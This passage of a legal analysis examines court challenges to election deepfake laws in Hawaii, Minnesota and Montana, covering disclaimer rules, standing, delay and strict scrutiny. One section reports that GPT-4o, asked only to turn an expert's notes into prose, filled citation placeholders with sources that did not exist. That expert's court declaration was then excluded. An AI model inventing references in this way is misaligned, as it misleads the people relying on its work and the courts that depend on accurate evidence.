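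Her ruling therefore goes further than the California decision in one respect, because it means that a law can fail a facial challenge even if it covers both flattering and damaging deepfakes.

### Which alternatives the state failed to rule out

Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, even though the record did not show whether legislators had considered any real election deepfakes. She also found no research in the record that clearly supported their claim about election-related violence.

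Hawaii lost on narrow tailoring. It did not deny that less restrictive measures existed, arguing only that they would work less well.

| Alternative | Hawaii's response | Park's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech, such as official corrections, a public database of deepfakes or crowd-sourced fact-checking | Deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections to work | Viable, despite conflicting expert evidence |
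| Public education about spotting deepfakes | Less effective, and would need more resources than a ban | The state had not shown it would be less effective, and cost does not justify restricting speech |
| Existing laws on false voting information, defamation, privacy and copyright | No direct response | The state had not shown that they were insufficient |

Hawaii's own expert weakened the state's case on education by agreeing that people with better media literacy are less likely to believe deepfakes. The state also conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation. This concession helped show that the Act had valid uses, but it also suggested that Hawaii didn't need a new law for them.

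Park's finding on counter-speech is less secure. Park herself stated that a judge deciding a case without a trial is not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence. Yet she found counter-speech to be a viable alternative while acknowledging that the experts disagreed about whether it works. The state had the burden of proof, but a trial could have tested the two experts' claims.

Part of that dispute concerns whether a deepfake is uniquely dangerous because it looks like evidence. The plaintiffs' expert, Lucas, testified that deepfakes are no more threatening than older kinds of misinformation. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, Hawaii's expert had cited Lucas's research for the finding that a deepfake is "about as deceptive" as the same falsehood in text or audio. If that finding is right, voters would be about as likely to believe a written report of the state senate candidate's bribery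 confession as a fake video of it. One line of research cannot settle this for every kind of fake, but it weakens the case for regulating deepfakes but not written lies.

In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) welcomes the ruling. He advises lawmakers to seek measures that restrict less speech and to leave room for satire, whose protection he traces to the Supreme Court's decision in favor of *Hustler* magazine. He also quotes Brandeis on counter-speech, including the condition that there be time for it.

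Neither Calvert nor Park separately considers a fake released too late to rebut. A media literacy course would do little for a candidate whose fake confession appears at 9 p.m. the night before an election. But Hawaii could not easily rely on that example, because Act 191 applied for about nine months. A candidate would have had until November to rebut a deepfake posted in February.

### Was it a ban or a labelling rule?

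Accounts of the case differ on whether the law banned deceptive media or required labels. The Washington Times described a law "banning" such media, while The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, treated it as a labelling rule in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*. Public Citizen had supported a related Hawaii bill in 2024, arguing that it did not prohibit deepfakes.

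Act 191 let people make serious deepfakes as long as they labelled them, so the activist could have complied by adding a disclaimer to her deepfake of a bribery confession.

According to Alliance Defending Freedom, Hawaii did not dispute that the disclaimer compelled speech. Like California, the state argued for exacting rather than strict scrutiny. It added that satirists could put the disclaimer above or below their own message. Park held that a forced disclaimer changes what a speaker says, so strict scrutiny applies even to a rule meant only to inform the audience. She agreed that the label would spoil the plaintiffs' satire, quoting Mendez's line that a mandatory label would "kill the joke".

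O'Brien's images show why the size rule was a problem. If the largest words in a picture were "Free speech is cancelled" on Green's sign, the disclaimer would have had to be at least as large and to state that someone had manipulated the image and that the scene never took place. Even below the picture, that much text would have competed with the joke. An enormous label might have made the sign reading "Satire and parody require labels" funnier, but the First Amendment normally leaves that choice to the speaker.

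The Act covered only media that would convince a reasonable person, so the state could argue that obvious parody needed no label. Its Campaign Spending Commission had supported disclaimers where "the deception is not obvious" (Izumi-Nitao, 2024, *Testimony on S.B. No. 2687, Relating to Elections*). But satirists often imitate real images closely, and O'Brien could have gone to jail if she misjudged whether an official or a hostile voter group would find her work obvious enough.

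Act 191 was a labelling rule in form, but it worked much like a ban for satirists unwilling to spoil the joke with a label. Park did not consider the label's size separately or decide whether a shorter one would be constitutional. She also compared the Act with education and fact-checking without asking how much less a label restricts speech than an outright ban. Her order shows that allowing labelled deepfakes does not by itself save a law, but it leaves largely open whether a state could require a modest label on seriously deceptive material.

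### Why the wording was too vague

Park also held that Act 191 violated the Fourteenth Amendment, mainly because of the phrase "reckless disregard of the risk", which the attorney general's office had proposed in order to make prosecutions easier. The phrase required both speakers and officials to predict how voters would react to a deepfake, which left room for officials' own political biases.

The image of Trump endorsing Green illustrates the difficulty, since it might lose Green votes among Democrats or win him votes among Republicans. But whether it helped or hurt him might not have mattered under Act 191, because the law also covered the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters". That part of the test was more overbroad than vague, because political advertisements are supposed to change votes, and a speaker could assume that almost any effective one created the risk.

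### Whom the order binds, and what Hawaii did next

Park permanently barred Hawaii's attorney general, the members of the Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecutor from enforcing Act 191. Unlike Mendez's final order on AB 2839, her order was not limited to protecting the plaintiffs. She ruled on a Friday, and the 2026 restrictions were due to begin the following Monday, so these officials could not enforce the Act at any point in that year's campaigns.

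Prosecutors in Hawaii's other counties were not defendants, and neither were the candidates and voter groups whom the Act allowed to sue. As in California, the injunction does not directly bind them.

Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025, updated May 2026) reports that Hawaii chose not to appeal. The Ninth Circuit therefore never reviewed the decision. The public defender had warned about legal bills, and the state agreed to pay the plaintiffs $118,237.47 in fees and costs if the legislature approves the money in its 2027 session, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Joint Fourth Stipulation to Extend Time to File Bill of Costs* (2026).

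The legislature does not appear to have replaced Act 191 before the midterms. Ballotpedia's *Hawaii enacts seven election bills in 2026 session* highlights a restriction on corporate political activity, not a new deepfake law. On 14 July 2026, Green signed the Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 247* (2026), a general law on AI imitations of real people. It forbids knowingly publishing a realistic AI imitation of someone without their consent if it causes harm, appears in a commercial advertisement, or is used to commit fraud, defamation, harassment or another crime. The person depicted can sue for damages, and the attorney general can seek a court order in cases of widespread harm.

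Act 247 avoids several of the faults that Park found in Act 191, but it exempts parody, satire, criticism and "political or educational expression". These exemptions probably cover most campaign deepfakes. A candidate shown confessing to a bribe could argue that a deliberate, defamatory fake is not political expression, but the statute does not define the term.

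## Why did Minnesota's ban stay in force?

Minnesota's ban stayed in force because no court had decided whether it violates the First Amendment. Christopher Kohls, the satirist who defeated AB 2839 in California, challenged the ban in 2024 with Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative. A federal judge held that Kohls lacked standing because the law did not cover his labelled parodies. Franson had standing, but the judge refused her a preliminary injunction because she had waited sixteen months to ask for one. The Eighth Circuit affirmed in February 2026 without considering whether the law is constitutional.

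### What the law prohibits

The ban, section 609.771 of the state's criminal code (*Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*), defines a deepfake as a recording, image or similar representation "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that someone said or did something they did not. Making it must also have depended substantially on technical means rather than another person's skill at impersonation, so an AI clone of a candidate's voice can qualify but a human impressionist's imitation can't. The person depicted need not be a candidate, so a fake endorsement by a popular hockey player would also count.

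Sharing a deepfake without the consent of the person depicted is a crime if the sharer knows it is a deepfake, or recklessly disregards whether it is, and intends to injure a candidate or influence an election. The law applies to races for every office from Congress to the local school board. Because an intent to influence the result is enough, it covers flattering deepfakes as well as damaging ones. The only exemption is for broadcasters and cable systems that federal law requires to carry a candidate's advertisement, so satire, news reporting and labelled material are not exempt.

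The legislature passed the law in 2023 and changed it in three ways from 1 July 2024.

| | 2023 version | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knew, or reasonably should have known, that the item was a deepfake | Knew, or recklessly disregarded whether it was |
| When the ban applies | 90 days before an election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and from the start of absentee voting before a primary or general election |
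| Political penalty | None | Loss of the nomination or office, and disqualification from appointment to that office and some others |

The new time limits added party conventions but shortened the period before an election, because absentee voting in Minnesota starts only 46 days before a general election, which in 2026 was 18 September. Both courts nevertheless described the change as an expansion. The activist's fake confession of 13 October would have fallen within the ban, but the same video posted 70 days before the election probably would not.

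The political penalty applies to candidates for state or local office. If the state senate candidate's opponent had been convicted of posting the fake confession, the judge would have had to declare the opponent's nomination or seat forfeited, even for a first offence carrying at most 90 days in jail. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), Kohls and Franson's lawyers call this penalty apparently unique and argue that it is unconstitutional on its own because it could overturn the voters' choice.

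People other than prosecutors can also enforce the law. The person depicted in a deepfake, or a candidate it is likely to injure, can ask a judge to stop someone from sharing it, as can the attorney general and any county or city attorney. They can seek an order against a person "reasonably believed to be about to violate" the law, so a judge could block a video before anyone had seen it.

### Why Kohls could not sue

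Kohls and Franson sued Attorney General Keith Ellison and Chad Larson, the chief prosecutor in Franson's county, on 27 September 2024, ten days after Kohls sued in California. They asked for a preliminary injunction on 11 October. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied it on 10 January 2025, two months after the presidential election (*Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

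Kohls relied on his Harris parody and on a second video, an imaginary phone call between AI versions of Harris and Governor Tim Walz, in which the fake Harris says "we're both radical communists". On YouTube, both videos had "PARODY" in the title and a notice that the sound or visuals had been significantly edited or digitally generated.

Provinzino reasoned that parody protected by the First Amendment cannot be a deepfake under Minnesota's law. The law covers only media that a reasonable person would believe, and the First Amendment protects parody because nobody could reasonably take it as stating facts. Kohls's labels told viewers not to believe the videos, so he faced no threat of prosecution and had no injury to sue over.

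The Eighth Circuit agreed on 9 February 2026. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) also rejected Kohls's two other grounds for standing. Kohls said that he posted unlabelled videos too, but he had given the district court no evidence of any. He also argued that the ban would deter other people from sharing his work and reduce his income. But the Harris video had been shared more than 240,000 times on X, and Kohls had not shown that the law deterred anyone or cost him money. Colloton left him free to offer more evidence when the case resumed.

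Franson had shared the same Harris video from Elon Musk's account, which posted it without a label. Provinzino held that a reasonable person could have believed this version, so the ban arguably covered Franson's post and she could sue. Minnesota replied that the script was too implausible to fool anyone. But the state's own expert had written that deepfakes are "plausibly realistic, so much so that users often cannot tell". Governor Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had also treated Musk's post as realistic. Franson shared another image, in which Walz waves so hard that his forearms fly off. Provinzino was much more confident that no reasonable person would believe this one, with or without a label.

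### Does a label in the title protect a parody?

Kohls and Franson asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. Their main objection, in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), was that Kohls had put "PARODY" in the title of the YouTube page and not in the video. They argued that the statute's test is how realistic the recording is, and that words beside a recording cannot make it less realistic. They added that the legislature had not written an exception for parody and that the judges had in effect created one.

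Southeastern Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group whose lawyer had earlier represented Kohls and Franson, argues in its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that "realistic" means technically convincing. The same definition requires technical means and excludes human impersonators, which suggests that legislators were worried about the quality of the imitation, not whether its maker was joking.

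The courts' reading also has support in the text, because the definition depends on what a reasonable person would *believe*, and people usually look at a title before deciding whether to believe a video. Defamation law considers context in the same way. But this reading oddly makes the same file lawful on Kohls's page and arguably criminal on Franson's.

Both readings are plausible, which should have helped Kohls, because a plaintiff needs to show only that the law *arguably* covers the planned speech. Colloton applied that test to Franson, but he wrote only that Kohls's videos "are not deep fakes under the statute". Provinzino wrote in December 2025, in X Corp.'s challenge to the same law, that it was "not entirely clear" whether the Eighth Circuit required arguable or actual coverage. Kohls would probably have had standing in Hawaii, where Judge Park asked only about arguable coverage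 and let the Babylon Bee sue.

One answer to the petition is that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must make a "clear showing" of standing, which is more than a plaintiff needs at the start of a case. Under that standard, the lack of evidence about unlabelled videos is a reasonable ground for ruling against Kohls. The standard does less to explain the ruling on his labelled videos, because that dispute was about what the statute means.

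The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case in early April 2026 and gave no reasons, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

### How safe parodists are in practice

A satirist who clearly labels a video is safer in Minnesota after these rulings. The Eighth Circuit's decision binds federal district judges in the state. Ellison's lawyers argued that the law did not cover Kohls's parodies, so prosecuting one later would be awkward for Ellison.

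Parodists are still not fully protected. Minnesota's courts would hear any criminal prosecution under the statute, and they have final authority over what a state law means and can disagree with a federal court's reading. Neither ruling bars anyone from enforcing the law. A county attorney who was not a defendant could still charge a parodist, and a candidate could ask a state judge to block the video. The parodist could cite *Kohls v. Ellison* in defence and would have a good chance of winning, but would first have to hire a lawyer. According to the petition, the legislature could also amend the statute to cover labelled parody.

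Reposting is the bigger weakness, because a label in a video's title is lost when someone reposts the video without it, as Musk's post showed. Kohls would have a strong argument that he had shared only a labelled version, but his fans could be liable for sharing it without the label. The law requires knowledge or recklessness, so a fan who understands the joke and shares the video hoping to hurt Harris's campaign could be guilty, while someone who shares it believing that her AI-generated voice is real probably is not.

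Kohls could avoid most of this by keeping the word "parody" on the screen throughout. California tried to require a similar label, and Judge Mendez held that forcing it on satirists violated the First Amendment. Minnesota does not require a label, but under the courts' reading, a satirist who leaves it out has to rely on the joke being obvious. Walz's flying forearms are obvious enough to be safe, but a convincing voice clone that says something only slightly absurd is a much harder case.

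The courts' reasoning could also help people who are not joking. If the activist had put a large notice on her fake confession saying that it was AI-generated and that the conversation never took place, a reasonable person who read the notice would not believe the video, so it might not be a deepfake under the statute. Neither court reached that conclusion, and the statute does not exempt labelled material. But if a state court accepted the argument, Minnesota's ban would work much like a disclaimer requirement that doesn't prescribe the wording.

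### Why sixteen months was too long

Courts treat a long delay in seeking a preliminary injunction as a sign that the harm is less urgent. Provinzino measured the delay from 26 May 2023, when Walz signed the law, to 11 October 2024, when Franson asked for the injunction. She noted that Kohls had challenged California's law on the day Newsom signed it.

Franson said she had not realised how broad the law was until 29 July 2024, when she saw another legislator's warning about it on X. Provinzino did not accept this, because Franson had voted for the bill. Franson's lawyer then argued that there had been no elections in 2023, but Minnesota held state and local elections that year. On appeal, Franson narrowed the argument to federal elections, but she had told the court that she shared satire about "real politicians" with her constituents, without limiting this to federal politicians.

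Franson's best argument was that the legislature had changed the law in July 2024, only three months before she asked for the injunction. Colloton answered that the amendments altered only the timing and the penalties, and that the ban had arguably covered her speech since 2023. He overlooked the change to the required state of mind, but that change narrowed the law and so would not have helped her. The new penalty is harder to dismiss, because a legislator might risk a $1,000 fine for a joke but not her seat, which the law did not threaten until July 2024. However, Franson had weakened this argument by not claiming that the amendments changed her view of whether the law covered her posts.

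Provinzino gave a second, less persuasive reason, that Franson's harm was "self-inflicted" because she had voted for the law. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the election provision came between two provisions on sexual deepfakes, and legislators often vote for bills that contain things they dislike. Colloton mentioned the vote only to show that Franson knew about the law.

The rehearing petition argued that delay should count against a plaintiff only when it is too late for a court to prevent the harm, because a law against criticising the government would do as much harm in its tenth year as in its first. It cited an earlier Eighth Circuit case about a University of Minnesota gymnast who wanted his team reinstated but waited until most of the coaches and other gymnasts had left. Franson, by contrast, could still benefit from an injunction. The Ninth Circuit is more lenient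 about delay, and in 2019 it did not treat delay as decisive for a plaintiff who had waited 21 months after learning of a law.

The petition is right that a ban on speech does harm for as long as it is in force. But a speaker's delay in seeking an injunction is also evidence of how much the law deters that speaker, and Franson shared the Harris video more than a year after voting for the ban. Colloton also had the support of a 2018 Supreme Court decision, *Benisek v. Lamone*, which requires "reasonable diligence" from people who seek preliminary injunctions, even when they say that the government is violating their First Amendment rights.

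The ruling has already affected another case. In July 2026 xAI, an AI company founded by Musk, asked for an emergency order against a Minnesota law on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. Judge Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused to act before the law took effect and cited Provinzino's decision. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and filed its motion three days before the start date. Because of this delay, xAI did not get immediate protection, but it could still win an injunction, since Frank agreed to hear the request on a fast schedule in August.

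### The expert who cited studies that did not exist

To defend the ban, Ellison had filed statements from two experts who argued that counter-speech is not enough to defeat deepfakes. One was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who directs the university's Social Media Lab. His statement cited research that did not exist.

According to the law firm Dechert (2024), Hancock had written a list of points with the placeholder "[cite]" where he meant to add references. He then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn the points into paragraphs. The model replaced the placeholders with invented sources, and Hancock did not notice when he reviewed the draft. He later admitted three citation errors, two of them references to nonexistent studies.

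Ellison asked to file a corrected version of Hancock's statement. Provinzino refused and excluded the whole statement, writing that Hancock's citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court", as eDiscovery Today (2025) reported. She did not doubt Hancock's expertise on AI and deepfakes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses* (2025), she also accepted that Ellison's office had not known about the errors, but suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI.

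The exclusion did not affect who won. Provinzino wrote that the expert evidence was "largely irrelevant" because it addressed the First Amendment and she had decided the motion on delay. The state's other expert remained in the case, and his description of deepfakes as "plausibly realistic" helped Franson establish standing.

Losing Hancock as an expert could matter more when a judge considers the merits. California and Hawaii both lost partly because they could not show that counter-speech would fail, and Hancock's statement addressed that question. The Eighth Circuit has also demanded strong evidence, as when it ruled against Minnesota's law on ballot-question lies in 2014. The false citations do not prove that Hancock was wrong about deepfakes, and Ellison can probably find another expert before a final ruling, but until then the state has less evidence that counter-speech would fail.

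### Where the case stood during the midterms

Provinzino promised in January 2025 that a decision on Franson's constitutional claims "will eventually be made". The plaintiffs' own strategy helped postpone it. They appealed on 7 February, both sides then agreed to pause the rest of the case, and Provinzino paused it on 12 March, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a summary by Hefter and Holihan (2025) for a civil rights case database. Colloton pointed out that the district court could probably have moved towards a final ruling during the year the appeal took. When the plaintiffs' lawyer told the appeals judges that the plaintiffs wanted "guidance" on the First Amendment, Colloton replied that his court does not give guidance on questions it does not need to decide.

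After the Eighth Circuit refused a rehearing, the district court put the case on hold for possible coordination with X Corp.'s challenge, which Ellison was still asking the court to dismiss that September. No court appears to have ruled on the First Amendment claims in either case by early December 2026, so the ban applied throughout the last weeks of the midterm campaign.

The Eighth Circuit was willing to block a Minnesota election law in 2026 when it thought the plaintiff was entitled to relief. On 20 August it ordered a preliminary injunction for the Minnesota Voters Alliance, a conservative group, against a different state law on election misinformation, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). The order protected only that group and did not concern deepfakes.

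Franson can still win a permanent injunction, because the Eighth Circuit said her delay need not prevent one. A different speaker might also get a preliminary injunction sooner. Someone who had only recently started making political deepfakes, did not label them and sued promptly would avoid most of the problems that defeated Kohls and Franson.

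## What did the Montana court decide seven weeks before the election?

On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that Montana's deepfake law, SB 25, probably violates the First Amendment. She barred the state from enforcing it against a political committee, Accountability in State Government, and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, while their lawsuit continues. SB 25 allows deepfakes that carry a disclaimer, as Hawaii's law does, but it also exempts satire and parody, which Hawaii's does not. The state argued that this exemption already protected Bartel.

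### What SB 25 covers

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) covers AI-generated content and other digitally manipulated media depicting a candidate or party, if the aim is to damage the subject's reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter". The media must also appear to a reasonable person to show something that did not happen, or give a "fundamentally different understanding" of someone's speech, actions or appearance than the original would. Adding a badge to a candidate's jacket in a genuine photograph can therefore make it a deepfake.

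The law restricts people and organisations that "pay for or sponsor" a deepfake while "working in an official election capacity", a phrase it does not define. A committee that buys campaign mailers probably qualifies. The activist who posted the fake bribery confession might not if she acted alone and paid nobody. Sponsors are liable if they knew or should have known that the material was a deepfake, so carelessness is enough. By contrast, California's AB 2839 required malice, and Hawaii's Act 191 required recklessness.

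Montana's statute applies "within 60 days of the initiation of voting", but MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the window as 60 days before an election. Absentee voting in Montana starts about a month before election day. If the 60 days run back from then, the window for the 2026 general election opened in early August and would have covered a fake posted 70 days before the election.

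A sponsor can avoid liability by adding a disclaimer stating that AI has "significantly edited" the item and that it "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In print, the disclaimer must be in bold type and at least 12 points. In video, it must stay readable throughout and take up at least 4% of the picture's height. In audio, it must last at least eight seconds.

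News programmes may show a deepfake if they make clear that it may not be accurate. Broadcasters are not liable for deepfakes in paid advertisements, and online services are not liable for content that others provide. Satire and parody need no disclaimer, but the law does not define either term.

A candidate or party can sue for a court order and legal fees. If they prove actual damages, they can recover those and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Complaints can also go to the Commissioner of Political Practices, Montana's campaign regulator, and the penalties increase each time the commissioner upholds one:

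| Complaint upheld | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First | Civil penalties |
| Second | Referral for misdemeanour prosecution, with up to six months in jail and a $500 fine |
| Third | Referral for felony prosecution, with up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine |

### The pronoun pins and the gas pump

Bartel's committee sends voters mailers about legislators' records. *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) describes three mailers from the 2026 primary campaign, none of which carried the disclaimer. Two showed candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins, to criticise legislation they had supported. The third showed a candidate gripping a gas pump, with dollar bills pouring from the nozzle and the price reading "Arm" and "Leg", to criticise a vote to raise the gas tax.

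The candidates and their allies responded by filing three complaints with the Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus. The first that AI Challenge Watch lists, dated 20 April 2026, came from a state representative named Carlson. Nine days later, Gallus's office wrote to Bartel, telling the committee that it was investigating and setting a deadline for a response. If Gallus had upheld all three complaints, Bartel could have gone from a civil penalty to a felony referral under SB 25 over a single primary campaign.

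Bartel and the committee sued Gallus, Attorney General Austin Knudsen and Kevin Downs, the county attorney for Lewis and Clark County, on 6 May. Their lawyer, Matthew Monforton, said "Montana legislators are the biggest crybabies in the nation," according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

On 17 July the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction. They wanted a decision by 25 September so they could send new mailers in early October. One would tell voters that a state senator, Dunwell, "voted to raise the gas tax".

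### Why the case survived the commissioner's change of position

Montana first argued that Bartel lacked standing because the mailers were clearly satire, so SB 25 did not cover them and he had no reason to fear it. A similar argument had worked for Minnesota against Christopher Kohls, whose videos carried a parody label.

Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, answered on 17 August that the state's words did not match its conduct, since the commissioner had sent a warning letter and all three complaints were still open. They also compared Bartel with Mary Franson, the Minnesota legislator who had standing because she shared the same kind of material without a label. Bartel also used no label and objected to having to use one.

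Three days later, on the eve of the hearing, Gallus changed course. He declared that the mailers were satire that used "humorous or outlandish images" to criticise voting records, and that he would dismiss all three complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The institute, which, with Monforton, represents Bartel, accused the defendants of trying to avoid a ruling they expected to go against them.

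The declaration raised the question of whether the case was moot. A federal court cannot decide a case once the dispute has ended and the court can no longer give the plaintiff useful relief. AI Challenge Watch reports that Watters held that the promised dismissals did not make the case moot. She also found that Bartel and the committee had legitimate concerns about enforcement because of the primary complaints and Gallus's own actions, according to *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026).

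The dispute was still live. Bartel's other lawyer, Adam Schulman, told KTVQ that the declaration covered only the three old complaints and "didn't speak to anything that could happen in the future". Someone could file a new complaint over the October mailers, and Gallus would have to decide again whether the images were satirical. A candidate could also skip the commissioner and sue directly, and Gallus's view of satire would not bind the judge.

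The exemption had also given Bartel little practical protection during the primary. Gallus took four months after Carlson's complaint to conclude that the mailers were satire, and by then the primary was over. The gas pump was easy to recognise as a joke, but the pins and flags were harder, because politicians do wear pronoun pins and hold pride flags. Janet Ellis, the law's sponsor, pointed out to KTVQ that the makers had started with real pictures of the candidates. A voter glancing at the mailer might have believed the pins and flags were real.

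The plaintiffs were in the awkward position of maintaining that the mailers did not break the law while asking a judge for protection from it. In their reply, Monforton and Schulman avoided conceding that the mailers were satire. They said the images were visual metaphors and that it was unclear whether these met the definitions of satire the state had borrowed from copyright law, such as imitation "for comic effect or ridicule". But it was enough for standing that SB 25 arguably covered the mailers, and the legislators who complained evidently thought it did.

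The state also argued that Bartel had waited too long to ask for an injunction, the objection that defeated Franson. Bartel had asked about ten weeks after suing, and his lawyers replied that he had no reason to hurry because SB 25 applied only near an election. Watters granted the injunction despite the state's objection. She held that once the plaintiffs had raised a serious First Amendment question, the likely harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest all favoured them.

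### Does SB 25 punish only hostile deepfakes?

Watters found that SB 25 discriminates by both content and viewpoint. It discriminates by content because it applies only to depictions of candidates and parties. Monforton and Schulman based their viewpoint argument on the law's wording about injuring a reputation. They argued that the law allowed flattering images, such as memes of Donald Trump praying or playing professional football, but prohibited one of him in a fascist's uniform.

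That description omits the half of SB 25's definition that covers material meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", which could include a fake video of a candidate pulling a child out of a river. The state could reasonably have argued that the law treated lies that help a candidate the same as lies that hurt one. According to the plaintiffs' reply, the state did not make that argument or dispute that the law was viewpoint-based.

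The finding still has some support in the law's text. An intent to injure the candidate's reputation appears to be enough for a hostile depiction to violate the law, even if the sponsor did not mean to deceive anyone, while a flattering depiction violates it only if the sponsor intended to deceive voters. If two committees altered the same photograph with the same software, the one attacking the candidate would be easier to punish. A legislature could remove this difference by requiring an intent to deceive in every case.

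### Why a smaller label did not save the law

SB 25's disclaimer was much less intrusive than California's and Hawaii's, which had to be as large as the largest text on the screen. Its line of 12-point type would not crowd out a picture of a gas pump. The plaintiffs complained that an eight-second spoken disclaimer could take up more than half of a short radio advertisement. It would take up that much of a 15-second spot, but just over a quarter of a 30-second one.

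Their better objection was to the disclaimer's wording. Under SB 25, a mailer stating that Dunwell had voted to raise the gas tax would also have to state that it showed conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The disclaimer refers to the picture, but some readers might think it refers to the vote. A label reading only "AI-generated image" would avoid this confusion.

The law covers images made with "other digital technology" as well as AI, but the required disclaimer always states that the item has been edited by AI. A committee that edited a photograph by hand in ordinary software could therefore use the exemption only by printing a false statement.

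Montana compared the disclaimer to the campaign finance disclosures that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Monforton and Schulman replied that those disclosures show voters who paid for an advertisement, whereas SB 25 makes speakers comment on the content of their own advertisements. Judges Mendez and Park had already rejected similar comparisons in California and Hawaii.

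AI Challenge Watch reports no separate holding on the disclaimer or on vagueness, so the order does not clearly establish that Montana's wording was itself unconstitutional. But the disclaimer was the main way to comply with SB 25, and the court ruled against the law despite that option.

### Which alternatives Montana had

Watters applied strict scrutiny. She accepted, as both sides did, that Montana has a compelling interest in the integrity of its elections, but she ruled against the state because SB 25 was not narrowly tailored to that interest.

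The plaintiffs had proposed much the same alternatives that Mendez and Park relied on: counter-speech, public education, defamation law and existing laws against interfering with voters. They also challenged the evidence. During the legislative debate, Ellis said she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana", and that people wanted to regulate them because they knew deepfakes were coming.

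A state can act before a deepfake changes an election, but a law based on predictions leaves a judge with little evidence that milder measures would fail. Montana weakened its case on this point when it defended SB 25 against the vagueness claim by arguing that reasonable people could tell whether something was a deepfake "in the vast majority of cases." The plaintiffs replied that, if so, counter-speech should work well.

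The plaintiffs' argument about existing law was less convincing. Montana had pointed to the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, and the plaintiffs answered that New Hampshire had charged the consultant responsible with felony voter suppression, but a jury acquitted him in 2025. Montana's voter-interference law, as Monforton and Schulman describe it, forbids force, coercion, threats and undue influence. A deceptive robocall that imitates a familiar voice does not obviously fit any of these. The law also would not apply to the fake bribery confession, because the confession does not interfere with anyone's ability to vote.

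SB 25 gave the candidate in the fake confession a faster remedy than a defamation suit, because it required state judges to give these cases priority over everything else on their dockets. A fast court order against seriously defamatory fakes is easier to justify than SB 25 as a whole, which also exposed Bartel to criminal penalties for adding pins to a photograph.

### Does *Moody* make these laws harder to strike down?

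Montana's most ambitious argument was about the facial challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned the Texas and Florida social media laws, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to determine each law's full range of applications before comparing the unconstitutional ones with the rest.

This test would have helped Montana. The plaintiffs' evidence was mostly about a few satirical mailers, which the state said were exempt. The state could have compared these with all the serious deepfakes that SB 25 would require campaigns to label, such as a fake confession in a television advertisement. If Watters had required a full comparison, Bartel might have had to show how often the law would restrict protected speech across the state.

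Montana also proposed an even stricter test, from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), which generally requires a challenger to show that a law has no valid applications. Monforton and Schulman pointed out that *Moody* itself described a lower standard for First Amendment cases.

The Ninth Circuit had already rejected Montana's reading of *Moody* in March 2026, in *Imperial Sovereign Court v. Knudsen*, a challenge to the state's restrictions on drag performances. The plaintiffs quote the court as holding that *Moody* did not displace older decisions applying strict scrutiny to content-based laws. If such a law fails strict scrutiny, "the analysis ends", and the law "is facially invalid and cannot be enforced against anyone".

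Under *Imperial Sovereign Court*, a judge first asks whether the law is content-based and then whether it survives strict scrutiny. The judge needs to make the comparison described in *Moody* only if the challenger argues that the law is overbroad, meaning that it has some valid uses but covers too much protected speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's summary, Watters followed this order, first finding that SB 25 was content- and viewpoint-based and then that it failed strict scrutiny.

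The decision makes other deepfake laws in the Ninth Circuit easier to challenge, since nearly all of them single out speech about candidates or elections. Judges no longer need to make the comparison that Park made as a precaution in Hawaii. Challengers also don't have to prove viewpoint discrimination, which was Mendez's reason for skipping most of that comparison in California.

The rule is hard on states because a law can fail narrow tailoring by covering too much speech, even if a narrower law could constitutionally punish some of it. *Moody*'s comparison would count those valid applications in Montana's favor, but *Imperial Sovereign Court* does not. SB 25's severability clause is meant to preserve the law's valid applications if a court finds others invalid, but it is of little use if nobody can enforce the law against anyone.

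One argument for the Ninth Circuit's approach is that speakers have to decide what to publish based on the law the legislature passed. A committee deciding whether to print a mailer cannot know which parts of an overly broad statute a judge would later preserve.

### Whom the order protects

As a fallback, the plaintiffs argued that even if Watters would not decide the facial challenge at this stage, she should protect their own mailers, because Montana had defended SB 25 only against the facial claims. The injunction she granted protects only those mailers, although her reasons apply to the whole law. She limited it to the plaintiffs because of *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision on how widely federal judges can block a law.

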